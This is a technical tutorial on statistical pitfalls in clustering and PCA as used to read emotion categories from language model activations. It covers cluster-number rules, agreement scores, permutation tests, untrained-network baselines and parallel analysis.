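In Tibshirani and colleagues' simulations, the gap statistic usually outperformed other methods. In Schubert's tests it correctly found one cluster in a bell-shaped cloud, where the silhouette score gave three, but it failed to recognise evenly scattered points as unclustered. Dalmaijer and colleagues say its designers intended it for well-separated clusters. The method compares the real data with random data, so it also depends on how well the random data represent data without clusters. Hennig warns that outliers or skew can make real data differ from such simple models even when there are no meaningful groups.

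Another criterion is stability, which the analyst tests by repeatedly clustering random parts of the data and checking whether the same groups return. Without B, single linkage at k = 2 splits the remaining five items into {A} and {C, D, E, F} instead of {A, B, C, D} and {E, F}, because A is now 4.1 from its nearest neighbor. Ward's method still puts A with C and D. A partition that changes as much as the single-linkage one when one item is missing does not support a strong interpretation.

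A partition can be stable without being meaningful. Hennig's example is a rectangle, twice as long as it is wide, filled evenly with points. K-means with k = 2 will cut it across the middle almost every time, although the points have no gap there. K-means could just as reliably cut a cloud of activations that is longest along valence into "positive" and "negative".

The apparent stability of concept-vector clusters depends on what the analyst resamples. If each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, drawing a new sample of stories will barely change it, so the clusters will look stable. Leaving out some of the concepts is a harder test, because it shows whether the clusters depend on which concepts were chosen.

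### Why the rules disagree

The rules disagree partly because data can have structure at several levels. One of Schubert's datasets contained 25 simulated clusters, some of which touched. A measure of how much each extra cluster improved the fit was highest at 8 clusters, which captured the large-scale layout. The silhouette score was best at 21, which separated the distinct clusters but left touching ones joined. The variance ratio criterion, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them, was best at 25. Schubert considers both 8 and 25 useful, for different purposes.

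Even knowing exactly how the data arose would not always tell us how many clusters there are. In *What are the true clusters?*, Hennig plots a distribution made from five bell-shaped components. It has only four peaks, because two components share a centre, and three dense regions at a suitable density cut-off. Five, four and three are all reasonable answers to how many clusters it has.

More data may not settle the number of clusters either. A common approach is to fit a mixture of bell curves and choose how many to use with a statistical criterion, such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Real data hardly ever follow such a mixture exactly, and Hennig notes that when they don't, the chosen number grows without limit as the dataset grows, because more curves always describe the true shape a little better. An analyst with a million activation vectors could therefore find many more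 "emotions" in the same model than an analyst with a thousand.

Hennig concludes that these rules define a best number of clusters rather than estimate a true one, so the user still has to decide which definition suits the application. Published demonstrations are a poor guide to that decision, because people who propose a new rule tend to show it on data where it works. The blog post *How many clusters?* quotes Hennig and Pietro Coretto admitting this. They wrote that "Sometimes nothing worked well" in their trials on other data.

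### Kleinberg's theorem and the purpose of clustering

Could a better method remove the need for these decisions? Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved a limit on what any method can do. Consider a rule that takes the distances between two or more items and returns a partition. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the partition unchanged.
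- **Richness:** every possible partition is the result for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** if distances within clusters shrink or stay the same, and distances between clusters grow or stay the same, the partition does not change.

Any two of them are compatible, and single linkage can satisfy each pair with a different stopping rule:

- Stopping at a fixed number of clusters violates richness, since partitions with any other number can never occur.
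- Stopping at a fixed distance violates scale invariance. With a limit of 2.5, the six items form {A, B, C, D} and {E, F}. If all distances double, only E and F are still close enough to merge.
- Stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency. With a limit of 21.5%, or 2.15, the clusters are {A, B, C}, {D} and {E, F}. Now move E and F ten units further away. The largest distance becomes 20 and the limit 4.3, so D joins A, B and C, although the only change was to move some clusters further apart.

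The theorem applies to clustering rules that use only the distances and must meet all the conditions. It does not show that clusters are unreal or that all clusterings are equally good. Analysts can often drop one of the conditions without loss, and anyone who runs k-means with a fixed k has already dropped richness.

The consistency condition is also stricter than it sounds. Suppose a method treats 100 scattered items as one cluster, and the items then contract into two tight groups without any distance growing. Consistency requires the method to keep reporting one cluster, although most people would now see two. Hennig makes this objection and notes that Kleinberg's own paper proposes a weaker version of the condition that avoids the impossibility.

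Hennig argues that the right clustering method depends on the purpose. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021), which ran the methods on 42 real datasets, likewise argues that each method has its own implicit definition of a cluster and that researchers have to decide which definition fits their problem.

Hennig distinguishes realist aims, where researchers want to discover groups that exist, from constructive aims, where they want to divide the data in a useful way. Someone who needs ten representative emotions for a test set has a constructive aim. K-means suits this aim well, even if there are no gaps between the clusters, because it keeps items close to the centre of their cluster.

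The claim that a model's activations contain families of emotion usually means that the families exist independently of the clustering method. K-means and Ward's method are less suited to supporting this claim, because they produce compact groups whether or not there are gaps between them. Methods that look for gaps can also be unsuitable, because real categories can overlap. The analyst therefore has to say in advance what a family would look like in activation space, then choose a method that can find it and a test that could show it is absent.

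### Three ways to set k in practice

Some analysts try several numbers of clusters (k) and keep the one whose groups are easiest to interpret. This is reasonable for exploring data, and expert judgment can reveal that a clustering is useless for its purpose. But the chosen partition cannot serve as independent evidence that the model's categories are like ours, because it was chosen for resembling familiar categories. A study that reports ten clusters of emotion words, for example, should also show the results for eight and twelve.

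Setting k to the number of human categories tests only whether the clusters' boundaries match those of the categories. This makes comparison easy and removes the temptation to search for the k that gives the best match. Hennig accepts that fixing the number is often as legitimate as the other decisions a user has to make. But the number is then an assumption, so if the analyst asked for six clusters, finding six does not support a theory of six basic emotions.

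Setting the number of clusters to the number of human categories can also hide a true match. Suppose a human scheme has one large category and five small ones, and the model's activations follow it exactly. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so at k = 6 it may split the large category and merge some of the small ones.

A match between clusters and the human scheme is the strongest evidence when the analyst selects k without looking at the labels, because the scheme then can't influence k. This holds only if the analyst also chooses the clustering method and the score without looking at the labels. Otherwise, an analyst who hopes for three clusters in the six items can report Ward's method with the silhouette score, while one who hopes for two can report k-means with the same score, and both can truthfully say they used an objective criterion to choose the number.

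A good compromise is to fix the method and the rule in advance, then report the agreement with the human scheme for a range of k and at least one other defensible linkage. Readers can then see whether the match appears at only one value of k.

### Trees and maps

A dendrogram, the usual picture of hierarchical clustering, is a tree with the items as leaves along one edge. Only the branching and the merger heights carry information. For n items, each of the n − 1 mergers can be drawn with either branch on the left, so the same tree has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible leaf orders. Six items have 32 possible orders, and 171 emotion words have about 1.5 × 10⁵¹.

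Neighbouring leaves may therefore be far apart in the data. Ward's tree for the six items can be drawn in the order C, D, B, A, F, E, which puts grief next to excitement, although no two items are further apart. An analyst could also choose an order that runs from unpleasant to pleasant, suggesting a continuous scale that the tree does not contain. SciPy can reorder the leaves to put similar items next to each other, but does not by default. Readers can judge how similar two items are by the height at which their branches meet.

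UMAP and t-SNE turn vectors with thousands of numbers into points on a flat map. Both are designed to keep each item close to its nearest neighbours, and both measure closeness relative to how crowded the item's surroundings are. Neither is designed to keep long distances to scale. As a result, a sparse region in a continuous cloud can become an empty gap on the map, and the width of a gap is a poor guide to how different two groups are. A plot of two principal components can hide a gap by laying distinct groups on top of each other, but because it is a flat projection, it cannot make two items look further apart than they are.

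Measuring separation on a two-dimensional map rather than in the original data can also mislead. Dalmaijer and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations with 15 features each, divided into real but overlapping groups. K-means assigned the observations about equally well with and without first reducing the data to two dimensions, but the reduction changed the silhouette scores. A silhouette score from a UMAP plot is therefore not comparable with one from the original activations.

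Analysts can avoid most of these problems by clustering the original vectors and using the map only for display. They can also use the same settings to map random vectors that have the same overall spread but no groups. If that map also shows islands, the islands in the first map are not evidence of categories.

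## Agreement scores and null baselines

An agreement score measures how closely a partition matches a human taxonomy. Some scores are high for almost any partition, so the analyst also has to know what the same procedure would score if the claimed structure were absent.

The six emotion words from the previous section illustrate how the common scores work. Suppose a human taxonomy divides them into feelings of loss, {A, B, C}, and feelings of well-being, {D, E, F}. K-means with k = 2 found exactly these groups. Average linkage and Ward's method found {A, B, C, D} and {E, F}, which wrongly groups D (calm) with the feelings of loss.

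### Scores that count items and pairs

Purity is the fraction of items that belong to the most common category in their cluster. Cluster {A, B, C, D} contains three loss words and cluster {E, F} contains two well-being words, so the purity is (3 + 2)/6 = 0.83.

Purity tends to rise with the number of clusters. Splitting a cluster in two never lowers purity, because the largest category in each part is at least as big as that part's share of the original largest category. When every item has its own cluster, purity is 1 for any taxonomy. K-means clusters at k + 1 need not subdivide those at k, so purity can occasionally dip as k increases. Unequal categories also inflate purity. If 80% of the texts are neutral, putting every text in one cluster gives a purity of 0.8.

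The Rand index instead measures the fraction of item pairs on which two partitions agree, meaning that both put the two items together or both keep them apart. The six words form 15 pairs. Four are together in both partitions (AB, AC, BC and EF) and six are apart in both, so the index is 10/15 = 0.67. With many groups, most pairs are apart in almost any two partitions, so even unrelated partitions can score high. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) derives an approximation that gives an expected Rand index of 0.82 for two unrelated random partitions into ten groups each.

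The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this with a formula that works for other scores as well:

adjusted score = (score − expected score)/(maximum score − expected score).

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for identical partitions, averages 0 for random ones and can be negative. In the example, 7 of the 15 pairs share a cluster and 6 share a category, so an average of 7 × 6/15 = 2.8 pairs would share both by chance. The actual number is 4. The formula uses the average of 7 and 6 as the maximum, so the ARI is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32.

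### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing an item's cluster reduces uncertainty about its category. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures that uncertainty, where each p is the share of items in one category. For two equal categories, H is 1 bit. The words in cluster {E, F} all belong to one category, so no uncertainty remains for them. Cluster {A, B, C, D} has a three-to-one mix of categories, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 4/6 × 0.81 = 0.54 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 bits.

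Normalized mutual information (NMI) usually divides the mutual information, here 0.46 bits, by the mean entropy of the two partitions, here 0.96 bits, which gives 0.48. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) also corrects for chance. Random labels would give 0.18 bits on average, so the AMI is (0.46 − 0.18)/(0.96 − 0.18) = 0.36. This formula uses the mean entropy as the maximum, but Gates and Ahn list at least six candidates for that maximum, so two studies can report different AMIs for the same pair of partitions.

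| Partition | Purity | Mean purity with shuffled labels | Rand | ARI | NMI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C, D}, {E, F} | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| {A, B}, {C, D}, {E, F} | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| {A, B, C}, {D}, {E, F} | 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| six clusters of one item | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |

Single linkage at k = 3, in the third row, has perfect purity although it puts calm in a cluster of its own. Its ARI is 0.71 because it separates two well-being pairs. NMI can mislead, as the first two rows show. It is higher for the three pairs in the second row than for the two clusters in the first, although both chance-corrected scores are lower.

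Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, describe two biases. Mutual information reaches its highest possible value when every item has its own cluster, even though such clusters reveal nothing about the taxonomy. Dividing by the mean entropy of the clusters and reference labels adds a separate bias, because the divisor then depends on the clusters under test. In their simulations, the traditional measures favoured algorithms that found too many groups. They propose correcting for the number of groups, then dividing by the entropy of the reference labels alone. They also point out that agreement need not be symmetric, since a person's town determines their country but not the reverse. Similarly, annoyance and rage can form separate clusters that both belong to the category of anger.

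An analyst who reports purity should therefore also report ARI or AMI.

### Correlating distances

Representational similarity analysis, described earlier, correlates the model's distances between items with human distances, without clustering the items first. Human distances can be ratings, the number of steps between items in a tree such as WordNet, or 0 for pairs in the same category and 1 for the rest.

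For the six words, pairs in the same category lie 2.6 apart on average and pairs in different categories 6.4 apart. The correlation between the pair distances and the 0-or-1 list is 0.70. A standard significance test wrongly treats the 15 pairs as independent and returns p ≈ 0.004. The permutation test instead shuffles whole words between the categories and recomputes the correlation each time. Of the ten ways to divide the words into two categories of three, the real one has the highest correlation, so the correct p-value is 1/10, about 25 times the standard test's value.

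This comparison uses no linkage or k, so it avoids several of the choices from the previous section. It also gives no information about gaps between groups.

### Shuffling the labels

The same kind of test works for the agreement scores. The analyst keeps the clusters and category sizes fixed, randomly shuffles the category labels many times, and scores each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels.

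With six words, the test can cover all ten ways to split them into two categories of three. In four of the ten, E and F share a category, and the ARI of {A, B, C, D} and {E, F} is 0.32, the same as for the real labels. In the other six, E and F are in different categories, and the ARI is −0.22. So p = 0.4, which means that putting five of six words in the right group sounds respectable but happens by chance four times in ten. For the three pairs, p = 0.6. Even the perfect match from k-means has p = 0.1, the lowest possible value for six items in two categories of three. This limit kept the study of six moral foundations from reaching significance.

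Adding a few items lowers the smallest possible p-value but leaves little room for error. Eight items in two categories of four have 35 arrangements, so a perfect match has p = 0.03. If the clusters swap one item from each category, p rises to 0.49. With two equal categories, a match with one such swap needs 14 items to fall below 0.05. More categories help, since nine items in three categories of three have 280 arrangements. Six or eight concepts are enough to suggest a hypothesis about how they group, but hardly enough to confirm one.

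Adding more texts per concept does not solve this problem. If a study has six concepts with 40 sentences each, shuffling the labels of all 240 sentences tests whether sentences about the same concept cluster together. Testing a claim that the concepts form two families requires shuffling the six concepts between the families.

With larger sets, the analyst draws a random sample of arrangements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the paper on explanations of untrained networks, gives the usual formula, p = (1 + m)/(B + 1), where B is the number of random draws and m is how many of them score at least as high as the real result. The lowest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so 20 draws are just enough to go below 0.05. Large datasets have the opposite problem to small ones, because with thousands of texts even slight agreement is statistically significant. The reader should therefore look at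 the size of the score.

If the analyst chose among several clusterings, the same choice has to be repeated for each shuffle. Complete linkage at k = 2 gave {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}, which also has an ARI of 0.32 and a p-value of 0.4. But an analyst who ran both complete and average linkage and reported the better score had two chances to get a high one. In six of the ten arrangements, at least one of the two clusterings reaches 0.32, so the correct p-value is 0.6.

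The same problem arises when analysts choose the best layer. If 16 layers each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 56%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that, as neural networks grow, they come to represent the world in the same way. Earlier studies had often compared every layer of one network with every layer of another and reported the highest similarity, which rises with the number of layers even for unrelated networks. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items and took the highest value again in each shuffle. After they corrected for this and for the width of the networks, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared, but agreement about which items are near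 neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same method and applies each shuffle to all the layers at once, which preserves the similarity between them.

### What counts as random

The usual ARI and AMI assume that a random partition has the same cluster sizes as the real one. Gates and Ahn call this the permutation model. They compare it with a model in which all partitions into k groups are equally likely, and with one in which all partitions are equally likely regardless of the number of groups. When one side of the comparison is a fixed reference, such as a human taxonomy, they recommend randomizing only the other side.

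The choice of null model can change the sign of a result. Suppose 100 texts fall into ten human categories of ten. A clustering with k = 10 recovers five categories perfectly, puts 46 of the other 50 texts into one big cluster and leaves the remaining four in clusters of one. Under the permutation model, the ARI is 0.40. If all partitions into ten groups are equally likely, it is −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Random partitions into ten groups mostly have clusters of similar size, so they agree with the taxonomy in separating most pairs. The big cluster joins 846 pairs that the taxonomy separates, which offsets the agreement gained from the five perfect clusters.

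Gates and Ahn found such reversals in real data. They applied hierarchical clustering to 35 studies of gene activity in tissue samples and compared the clusters with the known tissue types. In seven studies, the clustering did better than chance under the permutation model but worse than chance under a model that fixes only the number of clusters. In three others, the reverse happened. They advise using a null model that fixes only what the clustering method fixes, which is the number of clusters for k-means and for a tree cut at a chosen k.

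That advice makes sense for judging a clustering method as a whole, including the cluster sizes it produces. But few people would call the clustering of the 100 texts worse than random, since it found half of the taxonomy without error. The permutation model, which label shuffling also uses, is a reasonable choice for testing whether the right items were grouped together, given the cluster sizes. Average and single linkage often produce one giant cluster and some tiny ones, so a study that uses them should report the cluster sizes next to the score.

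### A ladder of baselines

Label shuffling is only one null baseline. The table puts the main ones roughly in order of how hard they are to beat.

| Baseline | What it keeps from the real analysis | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | the number of items and dimensions | the activations are not pure noise |
| Shuffled labels | the activations, the clusters and the category sizes | clusters and categories are related somehow |
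| Data with the same covariance but no clusters | the overall spread and the correlations between dimensions | the data are not a single bell-shaped cloud |
| Nonsense categories | the whole procedure, including how the analyst makes the concept vectors | the procedure does not produce a match for any categories at all |
| Untrained model | the texts, the tokens and the architecture | training contributed to the match |
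| Matched control | the procedure and the trained model | the match is special to these concepts |
| Plain word embeddings | the words in the texts | the model adds something to word statistics |
| Rival human taxonomy | everything except the categories | this scheme fits better than that one |

The baselines are not strictly ordered, so a result can beat a higher one and fail a lower one. For example, one taxonomy may fit better than another even though plain word embeddings match both as well as the model does. Beating a baseline supports only the claim in its row. A tiny p-value against shuffled labels is no evidence that the groups are discrete, that training produced them, or that the taxonomy is the right one. None of these comparisons can show that the model uses the categories, because showing that requires an experiment that changes the activations.

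Random vectors are too weak a baseline to be of much use. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically within about 0.02 of zero, and the activations for almost any two English sentences are more similar than that.

Shuffling the labels is a fair test of whether a match is due to chance. But if the texts about fear happen to be shorter or more colloquial than the texts about joy, clusters based on length or style will also score above the shuffled baseline.

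Shuffling at the end also leaves the earlier steps untested. Nonsense categories can help test them. A linear probe in 2,048 dimensions can perfectly separate 80 training sentences into two groups of 40 under almost any labelling, so a "concept direction" will exist even for two random groups. To test the whole procedure on meaningless input, the analyst has to form the nonsense groups before computing any concept vectors, then carry them through every later step.

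### Clusters where none exist

Psychologists have also faced the problem of false clusters. In *Entia Non Sunt Multiplicanda*, Toffalini, Girardi and colleagues (2022) reviewed 191 studies that sorted people into types by clustering their scores on cognitive and behavioural measures. The typical study had 322 participants and six measures, and found three types. None of the studies concluded that its participants formed a single group. Only 86 reported testing this possibility, and 65 considered only solutions with two or more clusters. In nearly half of the studies, the types differed mostly in overall level, with some people scoring low on every measure and others high.

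A clustering method can find several clusters in data from a single population. Toffalini and colleagues simulated 200 people from one population with no subgroups, giving each person eight scores that correlated at 0.30. They fitted mixtures of bell curves and chose the number of curves by the Bayesian information criterion. In all 1,000 runs, this method found between two and four clusters.

*Clusters that are not there* (Toffalini, Gambarota and colleagues, 2024), a later tutorial, shows that different clustering methods fail on different data. Each simulated dataset again came from one population, but now had 700 people with four scores each. For k-means, the tutorial first used the Duda–Hart test, which checks whether a dataset should be split in two, and then the silhouette score.

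| Data without clusters | Mixture model finds clusters | K-means finds clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated scores, slightly skewed (skewness 0.5) | 48% of runs | 1% |
| Scores that correlate at 0.35, no skew | 5% | 100% |

Each rate comes from 100 runs, so it is rough, but the contrast is too large to be chance. A mixture of symmetric curves needs extra curves to describe a skewed cloud. K-means has trouble with long clouds. Cutting a round, bell-shaped cloud of four variables through the middle lowers the sum of squared errors by about 16%, and the Duda–Hart test allows for that. When the variables correlate at 0.35, the cloud is longer in one direction, and a cut across it lowers the sum by about 33%. The test then rejects the single cluster because of the cloud's shape alone.

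The mixture model worked on correlated scores in the 2024 simulation but failed completely in the 2022 one, which had more variables and fewer people. To describe one long cloud of points, the model has to estimate every correlation between variables. With too little data, it gets a better score by covering the cloud with several simpler ones. The problem is far worse for activations, because a layer with 2,048 dimensions has about 2.1 million correlations and a study of emotion words may have only 171 vectors.

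A clustering method can find the right number of groups but put the wrong members in them. Toffalini and colleagues also simulated two real groups that differed by half a standard deviation on each of the four scores, which again correlated at 0.35. K-means found two clusters in every run, but their average ARI with the true groups was 0.06. It had split the data across their longest direction, as it would have done without the groups. Checking the method's assumptions within the clusters afterwards does not expose the error. In another example, two scores correlated at 0.50 in a single population. After k-means split the population in two, the correlation within each half was almost zero, so the assumptions appeared to hold.

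K-means can also cut a continuum of emotion vectors into pleasant and unpleasant halves, and the silhouette score may not show that there is no gap between them. Points spread evenly along a line have an average silhouette score of 0.63 when cut in the middle, well above the usual threshold of 0.5.

To correct for this, the analyst can generate random data that form a single cloud with the same covariance as the real data, meaning the same spread in every direction and the same correlations. For 171 vectors, the random data must lie within the space those vectors span, which has at most 170 dimensions. The analyst clusters many such datasets in the same way and checks whether the real data have a higher silhouette score or a larger drop in squared error. Real clusters can still stand out against this baseline because two distant groups differ in shape from a single long cloud, even when both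 have the same covariance. Cutting one bell-shaped cloud in half removes 64% of the squared error along its long axis, while separating two tight groups removes nearly all of it.

Skewed data may beat this baseline even without clusters, so the random data should match the skew where possible. Other tests check for more than one peak in the density without assuming bell curves, but they miss groups that overlap too much to leave a dip between them. Toffalini and colleagues suggest running such simulations before the study, with its planned number of items and variables, to learn how often the chosen method would report clusters that don't exist.

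### Dead salmon and untrained networks

If an analysis also appears to work on a network with random weights, its result cannot show what the trained network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should routinely compare trained networks with random ones. Its title refers to a dead salmon that seemed to show social emotion because the analysts ran many tests without correcting for the number of tests.

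The paper gives a similar example with BERT, an older language model. The researchers randomized all of BERT's weights, fed in 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components at several layers correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05), and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, as the paper says.

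Results that are large compared with guessing but not with a random network are harder to dismiss. With 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. Yet the test could not distinguish the trained network from 20 copies with random weights at any layer, although the later layers were starting to score higher than the copies. For parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained model did beat the random copies. In a third experiment, on a small model called Pythia-160m, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained word vectors at the input, which already contained much of the geographic information, but the final layers of the trained model still beat them. So comparison with an untrained network eliminates some findings and shrinks others, but real ones can survive it. Heap, Lawson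 and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, report a similar problem with automatic explanations of a model's features.

A match between human categories and clusters in a random network can be real. The network gives the same word the same vector every time and passes it through fixed, if arbitrary, transformations, which tend to keep similar inputs similar. Two reviews that both contain "awful" and "boring" will therefore end up close together. A match that arises this way would recur with new texts, but it comes from the texts and not from anything the network learned.

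Several experiments support this view. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched language models for individual dimensions that respond to one kind of meaning. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5, three trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84, and the same models with random weights scored 0.60 to 0.68. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between the input word vectors. In vision, *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compared each image's ten nearest neighbours in different networks. Two random networks with the same architecture shared 83% of these neighbours on average, while a trained network and a random one shared 19%. Random networks therefore arrange images in a consistent way, which training largely replaces.

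Untrained networks need not arrange inputs the way humans do. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) tested 79 architectures and found that the dimensions shared by untrained networks predicted human similarity judgments with an accuracy of 0.352, where chance is 0.333. Trained networks reached 0.438. An untrained network is therefore a weak baseline for images, but it is a stronger one for text because words already carry much of the meaning that the human categories describe.

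If an untrained model's activations match the human categories as well as the trained model's do, the claim that the model has learned families of emotion fails. It can still be true that the activations are arranged like families of emotion, but that is a much less interesting claim. Analysts can also keep the trained word vectors and randomize only the layers above them, as in the geography experiment, to test whether those layers add anything.

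*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activations as a baseline. This is a useful control for claims about single neurons, but not for claims about clusters. A rotation leaves all distances and angles unchanged, so k-means and hierarchical clustering would find the same groups, and those groups would match the human categories just as well.

### Controls, word vectors and rivals

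Even if the clusters match human categories better than an untrained model's clusters do, they may only reflect how the trained model arranges any set of related words. A matched control for 171 emotion words could be 171 cooking words, with the same number of families, stories per word, layer, linkage and k. If the cooking words match their families equally well, the study provides evidence about words in general but little about emotion.

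An analyst can test whether the language model was needed at all by using plain word embeddings as a baseline. Barenholtz could often identify a story's emotion from the average of its word embeddings, which suggests that this baseline will be hard to beat for emotion stories. The analyst should cluster the word averages by the same method and compare their agreement score directly with the language model's. Showing that only one score is significant against shuffled labels is not enough, because two nearly equal scores can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

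Suppose another theorist sorts the six emotion words into sorrow {A, B}, reflection {C, D} and elation {E, F}. Ward's method at k = 3 reproduces this scheme, and k-means at k = 2 reproduces loss and well-being, so both schemes can get an ARI of 1. Correlating the distances with each scheme avoids the choice of k and gives 0.70 for the two families and 0.59 for the three. But the range of chance scores depends on the number of categories, so each correlation must be compared with its own shuffles. The two-family scheme lies 2.5 standard deviations above its chance average, and the three-family scheme 2.1. Each scheme scores higher than every other way of sorting the words into categories of the same sizes, which gives p-values of 1/10 and 1/15, but six words are too few to decide between them.

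## Reading principal components as human dimensions

Many claims about emotion in language models concern axes rather than groups. An analyst runs PCA on a set of emotion vectors, sees pleasant words at one end of the first component and unpleasant words at the other, and concludes that the model has a dimension of valence. This method doesn't require choosing a linkage method or a number of clusters, but it can go wrong in other ways.

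### How PCA divides the variance

PCA usually starts by subtracting the mean vector and computing the covariance matrix, a square table with the variance of each activation dimension on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of dimensions everywhere else. The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, which are the directions that multiplication by the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the factor by which it is stretched or shrunk, and it equals the variance along that direction.

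Suppose there are only two dimensions, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. Multiplying the covariance matrix by (1, 1) gives (1.6, 1.6), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.4, −0.4). The eigenvalues are therefore 1.6 and 0.4. They add up to the total variance of 2, so the first component accounts for 80% of the variance and the second for 20%.

Principal component analysis chooses directions by how much the data vary along them, regardless of what they mean. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn neuroscientists that such methods optimise particular statistical features of the data, which need not agree with the most intuitive explanation. For example, the direction of greatest variance among emotion vectors could be valence or a difference in writing style.

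### How large a first component should be

Papers often report the first component's share of the variance as evidence of structure, so it helps to know how large that share would be in data with no structure. Once centred, 171 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions span 170 dimensions, and an even split would give each component 0.59% of the variance. Chance makes the split slightly uneven, and the first component gets about 0.85%. Any real set of activations will exceed that figure, because activation dimensions are correlated whatever the texts are about.

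A more demanding baseline applies when the analyst skips the centring step. Suppose k vectors have length 1 and every pair has cosine c. The table of their dot products has 1 on the diagonal and c elsewhere, so its largest eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)c when c is positive. The eigenvalues add up to k, so the first component's share is

[1 + (k − 1)c]/k.

The first component's share is 58% for six vectors with a cosine of 0.5 between each pair, and 90% for 171 vectors with a cosine of 0.9. If the cosines vary around an average of c, the share is at least as large as it would be if every cosine equaled c. A large share may therefore only reflect the vectors' similarity to one another, and the first component may be little more than their average.

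Centring subtracts the vectors' mean, which removes the part they share. Six centred vectors vary along at most five principal components, so the first must explain at least 20% of the variance. If the six vectors are equally similar to each other, each of the five components explains 20%. The shares that studies report for small sets of moral directions therefore mean little unless the reader knows how many vectors there were and whether they were centred.

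In parallel analysis, the analyst generates random data of the same size many times and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds that of the component with the same rank in the random data. The psychologist John Horn proposed this in 1965 to replace a rule that kept every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which in standardised data means every component that explains more variance than a single measure does. The older rule ignores sampling error, which would produce a largest eigenvalue of about 2.1 even with 65 unrelated measures of 297 people. Horn had real data of that size, and according to a retrospective in Psychometrika (2016), the older rule gave 16 factors and parallel analysis gave 9. McArdle (2016) quotes a colleague as saying that there is no best rule for choosing the number of factors, but that the eigenvalue-above-1 rule is the worst.

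For activations, shuffling each dimension's values separately across the items produces better random data than a random number generator does. It keeps each dimension's variance but destroys the correlations between dimensions. Keeping the variances matters when a few dimensions vary far more than the rest. If one dimension carries half the variance, the first component will account for at least half in the shuffled data too, so a share of 50% in the real data is no evidence of a pattern across dimensions. Requiring each component to exceed its share in random data can also be too strict for later components. If the first component of six vectors accounts for 60% of the variance, only 40% is left for the other four, so a second component with 18% could fall short of a random benchmark above 20%.

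Passing parallel analysis shows that the measures are correlated, but it doesn't show why. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* describes a version of a questionnaire about whether people can change their intelligence, with "intelligence" replaced by the nonsense word "gavagai". The responses yielded two factors that passed parallel analysis and accounted for 83.3% of the common variance. Statements that people can change their gavagai loaded on one factor, and statements that they can't loaded on the other. The respondents had no beliefs about gavagai, but they gave similar answers to similarly worded statements. Texts written to a template could produce components in the same way.

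### Sign, rotation and right angles

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because the opposite of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector. The sign can flip between two runs of the same software. A correlation of −0.8 with valence is therefore as good a match as +0.8, and a plot with joy on the left contains the same information as its mirror image with joy on the right.

When two components have nearly equal variance, a small change in the sample can also rotate their axes a long way. If the variances are exactly equal, every direction in the plane of the two components has the same variance, so the choice of axes is arbitrary. Suppose the second and third components have variances of 5.0 and 4.8, and a new sample adds a covariance of 0.2 between them. The axes turn by 32 degrees. With variances of 5 and 2, the same covariance would turn them by only 4 degrees. This may partly explain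 why arousal stopped aligning with the second component in most of Hollowell's random sets of 27 words.

*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) maps 401 members of the US House of Representatives by how often each pair disagreed over 669 votes in 2005. It uses multidimensional scaling, which finds coordinates that reproduce a set of distances and gives the same result as PCA if the distances are Euclidean. The first three eigenvalues were 0.132, 0.0076 and 0.0063, and the first axis separated the parties. In a simple model of two parties, each spread evenly along its own scale, the second and third eigenvalues are exactly equal. One axis can then order the Democrats and the other the Republicans, but rotating both axes within their plane would fit the data just as well. An analyst who finds two nearly equal eigenvalues should therefore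 interpret the plane rather than the individual axes, and check whether the same plane returns when some items are left out.

PCA also forces its components to be perpendicular, even if the model's directions are not. Suppose words vary independently and equally in pleasantness and familiarity, and the model represents these properties along directions 60 degrees apart in activation space. The first component will lie midway between the two directions, and the second will be perpendicular to the first. Each component will then have a correlation of 0.71, in absolute value, with each property. An analyst who had only pleasantness ratings would call the first component "pleasantness", and one who had only familiarity ratings would call it "familiarity", with equal justification.

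### Arches and circles from a single gradient

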